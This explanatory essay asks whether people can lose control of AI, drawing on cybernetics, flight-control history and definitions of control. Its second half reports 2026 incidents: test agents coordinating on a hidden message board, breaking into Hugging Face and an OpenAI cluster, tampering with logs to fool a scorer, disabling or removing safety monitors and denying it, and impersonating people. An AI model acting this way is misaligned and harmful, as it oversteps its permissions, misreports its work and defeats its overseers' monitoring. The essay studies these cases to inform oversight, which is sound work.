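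People can also lose control when software gives them more to respond to than they can handle. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals swamped with fake submissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court can examine 50 documents a day and receives 40. If AI raises the number it receives to 400, the judges lose much of their control over what counts as evidence, although no AI has gained control of the court. A system that predicted its controllers' responses would be even harder to deal with, because it could choose the disturbances they were least able to answer.

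### Delegating to faster machines

A weak controller can leave some of the work to faster machines. The X-29's pilot did not need to react in a hundredth of a second, because computers did it for him. He told them where he wanted to go, and they kept the nose from flying up. People might similarly use fast AI systems to watch and correct other AI systems.

Ashby explained why a weak controller can stay in control by comparing requisite variety with the conservation of energy. Conservation rules out getting power from nothing, but a driver with power steering can still turn a truck's heavy wheels with two fingers. Ashby thought people could also supplement their capacity to regulate. His 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes how to build hierarchies of regulators that allow what he calls an "amplification of regulation".

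The extra regulation comes from delegation, which lets people do slow thinking in advance and use it at high speed later. As a rough calculation, suppose a flight computer has to match each of 64 disturbances with the right one of 64 responses. Choosing one response out of 64 takes 6 bits, so filling in the whole list takes 64 × 6 = 384 bits of correct decisions. A person who can make 3 bits' worth of decisions a second would need 128 seconds. That is too long for a pilot in a gust, but an engineer can take months to prepare the list, and the computer can then use it 80 times a second.

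The engineer has to list the disturbances and responses before anyone has made the flight, so she may leave out a disturbance or choose a wrong response. The pilot then inherits her mistake and usually cannot see it, as happened with MCAS.

Engineers guard against some of these failures by duplicating components. The X-29 carried three digital flight computers, and if one failed, the other two could outvote it. But if all three contain the same design error, they will all produce the same wrong answer. Stein calls this a *generic fault*. As a precaution, the X-29 also had three analogue backups with much simpler control rules. The Airbus A320's designers used two brands of microprocessor in its four control channels and had different teams write the software for each brand. An AI that supervises another AI should differ from it in the same way, because two systems with the same training might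 make the same mistakes.

Delegation can also leave people unable to switch a machine off safely. The advice to "click it off" works on an airliner because a person can fly the plane by hand. If the control system of an unstable aircraft fails, Stein writes, "you eject or you die". The X-29's pilot still had formal authority over where the aircraft went, but he could not safely switch off its computers. People who come to depend on AI for work that is too fast for them would be in the same position, even if the AI never resisted being switched off.

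The people who do the slow thinking may also be planning for a different user. Elkus retells the story of Jessica, a fictional teenager with an old second-hand laptop, too little money for security software, and no time to learn to use the free kind. Someone gains access to the laptop and records her through its camera and microphone without her knowledge. Elkus points out that computer security developed to protect armies and large organisations, and that its solutions are often too complicated for people like her. Jessica can't control her own laptop, although experts can control such machines reasonably well.

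Delegation can still be necessary. The X-29 would probably have crashed within seconds without its computers, and even a more attentive pilot could not have done their job. But the pilot's safety then depended on whether engineers had foreseen enough of the possible problems, and on whether someone could find and correct the ones they had missed before one killed him.

### What counts as being in control

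If a pilot who leaves most of the flying to computers is still in control, control cannot mean deciding every movement. Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit control*, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *implicit control*, it stops at the first safe place. Under *aligned control*, it guesses that she wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated control*, it takes her to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded she needs the exercise.

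The autopilot of Air Inter 148 seems to have followed the crew's entry of 33 exactly, which would mean it was under explicit control. A colleague under implicit control would have asked whether the crew really wanted to descend so fast. But a machine that guesses what its operator means can guess wrong, and the operator may find it harder to predict than a machine that does exactly what it is told.

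Yampolskiy defines the AI control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He argues that this is impossible because each kind of control gives up some safety or some control. His argument against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!", which a system violates whether it obeys or disobeys. This proves only that no system can carry out every order someone might give it, which is also true of airliners and isn't considered a flaw in them.

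Yampolskiy's standard of complete certainty is also much stricter than the standards people accept elsewhere. Aircraft regulators allow a small chance of catastrophic failure. Yampolskiy would reply that a small chance is too much when all of humanity is at stake. He may be right, but that is an argument about acceptable risk and does not show that control is impossible. He also uses Conant and Ashby's theorem to argue that people could not control a superintelligence because they could not model it. But the theorem is about the best and simplest possible regulator, and a cruder one can be good enough. Elephant handlers, for example, controlled elephants without having a complete model of them.

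Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever people do. A controller must be able to set and change goals, and needs a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The controller also needs requisite variety, and any people or systems it relies on must have goals that fit well enough with its own. A delivery company whose drivers' goals fit its own is in control of its deliveries, even though it does not steer the lorries.

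Giving the drivers more freedom helps them deal with a closed road, but it also lets them do more things the company does not want. Chin and colleagues call this a trade-off between variety and alignment. It also applies to AI. A system allowed only eight kinds of action is easier to supervise but can deal with fewer problems.

This definition explains how a pilot can briefly lose control of the autopilot and still control the flight. It also leads Chin and colleagues to claim that people can lose some control to AI far below superhuman level, which the fake court evidence makes plausible. Oddly, it also implies that an airline passenger who reliably gets to Lisbon when she wants to has fairly good control of her journey, although she couldn't land the aircraft if the pilots fell ill. Chin and colleagues accept something similar for AI, and suggest that humanity might keep control of what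 it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. That would suit people well as long as the systems kept working towards what people wanted, including when that changed.

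## Whether current AI systems have goals and plan

Unlike a delivery company with its drivers, a crane operator never has to consider the crane's goals. An alarming act by an AI system isn't enough to show whether the system is more like a driver or a crane. Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to raise sales, and it deletes bad reviews. It may be doing the assigned task by means the owner would not approve. It may have picked up a goal in training that the owner never wanted, such as helping other shops' agents. Or the instructions may be at fault, because the owner carelessly wrote "get rid of the bad reviews". A crane can also carry out a bad instruction, but it can't look for unapproved ways to do what it is told.

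### Doubts about goals

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts calls "goal-directedness" a vague concept. Grace accepts that companies have reasons to build systems with goals, because a customer can then name an objective and leave the strategy to the system. But the arguments for expecting disaster often rely on a stronger kind of goal-directedness, that of a *utility maximiser*, which always does whatever scores highest on a fixed measure of how good outcomes are. Such a system has a reason to control almost anything that could raise the score. Two of them, one with the goal of making everything red and the other with the goal of making everything cubes, could settle on red cubes but might still fight over the energy needed to make them.

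No physical system maximises utility, because the calculations are too hard. Grace uses the term *pseudo-agents* for systems that push towards a goal without being maximisers, and she places them on a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end. A cleverer thermostat might also open the windows, and one near the far end might fund research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. *Weak pseudo-agents* are close to the ordinary thermostat on this spectrum. One of them might tidy a house reliably by following very many rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", but it would be unlikely to find strange new ways to tidy the house.

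Grace thinks customers may prefer the weaker kind, as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If she is right, AI systems might make strategic plans for a supermarket chain and still rarely do anything shocking. In 2022 she guessed that machine learning was producing something like the rule-following staff, but added that the systems of that time were not the concern.

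This is a good objection to the inference that a system with a goal will try to control everything. It also suggests a test, since a weak pseudo-agent should not find strange new routes to its goal.

An AI agent's goals come from its training and its instructions, as sceptics can point out, so developers can look there for the cause of a bad goal. But as with Samuel's draughts program, this does not mean the developers know what the goals are.

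### Measurements and experiments

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the figure for the best model was about an hour, and newer models have far exceeded that. An hour of programming usually involves finding mistakes and trying something else, so an agent that can do it is pursuing a goal.

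The hour is how long a person would need, though, and the agent may take much less. The agent also fails at half the tasks of that length. Most of the tasks have results a computer can check, which makes them tidier than ordinary work. METR also assigns the tasks, so it measures how well agents pursue the goals they receive, not whether they have others.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might lead an AI system to escape control. Three of the researchers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which on their scale means that the evidence points towards the risk but has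 serious weaknesses. The rating does not measure how probable the risk is.

Six of the properties received the same rating, including agency, self-preservation and *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system applies what it learned in training to new situations and pursues the wrong goal. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but it was unclear whether the models deceived people to pursue a goal or followed a pattern that an artificial prompt had suggested. The only two studies of autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without help, had conflicting results.

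The remaining property, situational awareness, was rated "weakly implausible". It matters for planning because a system that does not understand its own situation can hardly plan around its operators. But the rating depends heavily on how strictly one scores the studies, since the tests do not reliably distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text.

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, so their modest verdict is somewhat reassuring. But the studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025, and none was rated highly for whether its findings hold outside the experiment. Researchers cannot responsibly release a dangerous system to see what it does, though two organisations came close to doing so by accident in July 2026.

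### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of what the agents were trying to do. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Here, "the agent believed something" means only that the agent wrote so in its reasoning and acted accordingly.

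In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work in isolation. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one found it could leave messages for others on a shared server. About 1,200 agents used the server as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

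If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6 per cent of the agents used the board, though most of the others may never have found it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part in it.

The impossible tasks clearly mattered. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A never-solved task was therefore

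(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. The agents' conduct was thus partly a response to a faulty test. But the instructions also told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and a crane with an impossible load does not break into the crane next door.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they concluded from a published paper about the test that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn more about it. METR used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Many agents were counted in more than one category.

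This is planning, because the agents chose their actions by predicting how another system would respond. The plan was also a mistake, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, and the flags they already had would have earned full marks. Still, breaking into a company to find out how a test is scored is a strange enough route to a goal to meet Grace's standard, so it is hard to describe these agents as weak pseudo-agents.

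METR later found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no agent that considered the attack an intended part of the test. These findings contradict the suggestion in Fortune (2026), published in late July, that the AI did not know it was hacking, though not its suggestion that the AI was just completing a task. Scruples sometimes affected what agents did. One agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected. OpenAI also found agents that refused to join the attack. But in all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried.

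"Just completing a task" does not explain everything the agents did, either. Several ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to sacrifice its chance of success when others urged it to. It believed it had already spoiled that chance, so it may have thought it was giving up little. Other agents, though, did work for the group that they could not benefit from themselves.

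OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training agents to work together on a shared task. If so, OpenAI unintentionally taught them the goal of helping other agents, and this is the best evidence from July of a goal that nobody assigned. That goal is much narrower than wanting to control everything. However, 66 of the 100 agents also showed a broader interest in getting shared equipment or login details, which are useful for almost any task. Carlsmith and Russell had predicted this sort of instrumental goal.

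The agents also tried to deceive. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent altered them in small trials. METR found that they meant to fool the scorer, and saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. This finding is less certain than the others because the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading and could not rule out that it had misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model behind the other attackers as an internal research prototype that was not for release.

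People did regain control, but slowly and with some luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed that their access no longer worked and wrote that they would wait. But over the next six days, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests, and it later locked away the prototype.

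At a conference in November, Russell said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. That seems a fair description of the cluster, though OpenAI lacked information rather than the formal authority to stop the agents. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that the agents fought the shutdown. An OpenAI team had seen an earlier message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a server failure in early July did not grasp the board's significance. They rebuilt the server, which erased the board, and by 8 July agents in the new tests had made another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

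OpenAI had therefore lost control for weeks, like a crew that misreads the autopilot's mode. Unlike an autopilot, the agents were also trying to gain control of computers because it would help them with their task.

### The British test runs

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a smaller incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. The targets were simulated, but the agents had real internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The shares of runs with such an action were therefore

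Mythos 5: 9 / 43 ≈ 21 per cent

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 / 35 ≈ 3 per cent

and zero for the other 44 runs. The difference suggests that the model mattered as well as the test. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to get harmful code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

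The AISI agent's behavior is much closer to what critics of the cockpit argument fear than anything an autopilot has done. Unlike MCAS, the agent looked for another way when the maintainer resisted, and changed how it approached that person. But the maintainer was not its operator, and the agent did not try to break out of AISI's test environment.

AISI thinks the agents acted this way to complete the exercise, without anyone having told them to deceive. If so, they were pursuing an assigned task by unapproved means. The test was also partly at fault, because some of its instructions were wrong and led agents to believe there was no permitted solution. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. But in some runs, agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, so mistakes in the test cannot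 be the whole explanation.

AISI is unsure to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. If an agent believes that everyone it meets is a character in an exercise, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knows are real. This doubt applies much less to the Hugging Face attack, where agents wrote that they were attacking a real company without permission.

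The misconduct began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving the system. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. As at OpenAI, the operators could easily stop the agents once they knew about the misconduct.

### Cases from the autumn

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents interfered with the operator's means of control. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that on 3 October an agent was repairing a testing system under instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. The agent seems to have followed its instructions with absurd literalness, which Ng's experiment with GPT-4 had suggested language models do not do.

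Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. The removal could have resulted from careless copying. The denial is harder to excuse, although a model can also misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did. OpenAI has not decided whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring.

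In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects this happened because of how it trained models to resist *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in text an agent will read. If so, training meant to make the model safer led to behaviour nobody intended.

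Several of Anthropic's cases look more ordinary. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* describes an unreleased model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version was unavailable, the model went to the real website and submitted the form there. It did an assigned task by unapproved means, as a hurried clerk might. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide after testers told it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. The testers surely bear much of the blame.

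Mint also mentions an Anthropic model that stopped an attack once it recognised that the target was a real organisation. Anthropic called this a good sign but wanted further tests. The case shows that a capable agent can stop pursuing a goal when it learns that people would object, though a single case cannot establish how often models do so.

*Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, an article on the Russian site andreyex.ru relaying a BleepingComputer account, reports that researchers at Trajectory Labs tested how agents would handle an impossible task. They asked the agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the mathematics test. Some posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the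 experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and found the real one again.

Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. The agents' persistence came directly from their instructions, so it is poor evidence that they had a goal of their own. Their impersonation did not come directly from the instructions, and it is a risk that a crane operator does not face. An operator who makes a crane keep lifting may break it, but does not have to worry that it will impersonate someone.

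### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of these cases fit more than one explanation. Experimenters could learn more by repeating a case with one thing changed, because the explanations would then predict different results.

| Change to the experiment | Assigned task by unapproved means | A goal nobody intended | A badly configured test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the instructions and make the task solvable | Misconduct falls but persists where cheating is easier | Little change | Misconduct stops |
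| Give full credit for reporting that a task is impossible | Misconduct on impossible tasks mostly stops | Little change | Misconduct on impossible tasks mostly stops |
| Tell the agent its task is finished, but leave it running | Misconduct stops | Misconduct continues | Misconduct stops |

Some evidence already bears on the first row. Some AISI agents misbehaved despite adequate instructions, which is evidence against blaming the test alone. OpenAI also measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. Set-up evidently matters a great deal, which is encouraging for operators. But a 100-fold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

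OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, which should provide evidence on the second row. The closest evidence on the third row comes from the July agents that helped others to their own disadvantage, but this is an imperfect test because their own tasks were still running.

Behavioural experiments alone may not settle the question, since an agent that recognises a test might behave differently in it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to trace misconduct to the specific training that reinforced it, and to ask whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. OpenAI has begun this tracing and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the July prototype. This makes a learned tendency more likely, but does not show whether the tendency amounts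 to a stable goal.

The agent that removed its own monitor is the case most worth replicating for the cockpit argument. Experimenters could give many agents the same coding job and a monitor that interferes with the work for only half of them. If agents remove the monitor only when it interferes, they are probably being overzealous about the job. If they also remove it when it doesn't, they may tend to evade monitoring.

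Such an experiment would have to be large. If an agent removes a harmless monitor once in 100 jobs, the chance of seeing no removal in n independent jobs is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent only at

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299.

A test with 50 jobs would miss the behaviour about 60 per cent of the time, but a company that gave such jobs to 20,000 agents could expect about 200 removals.
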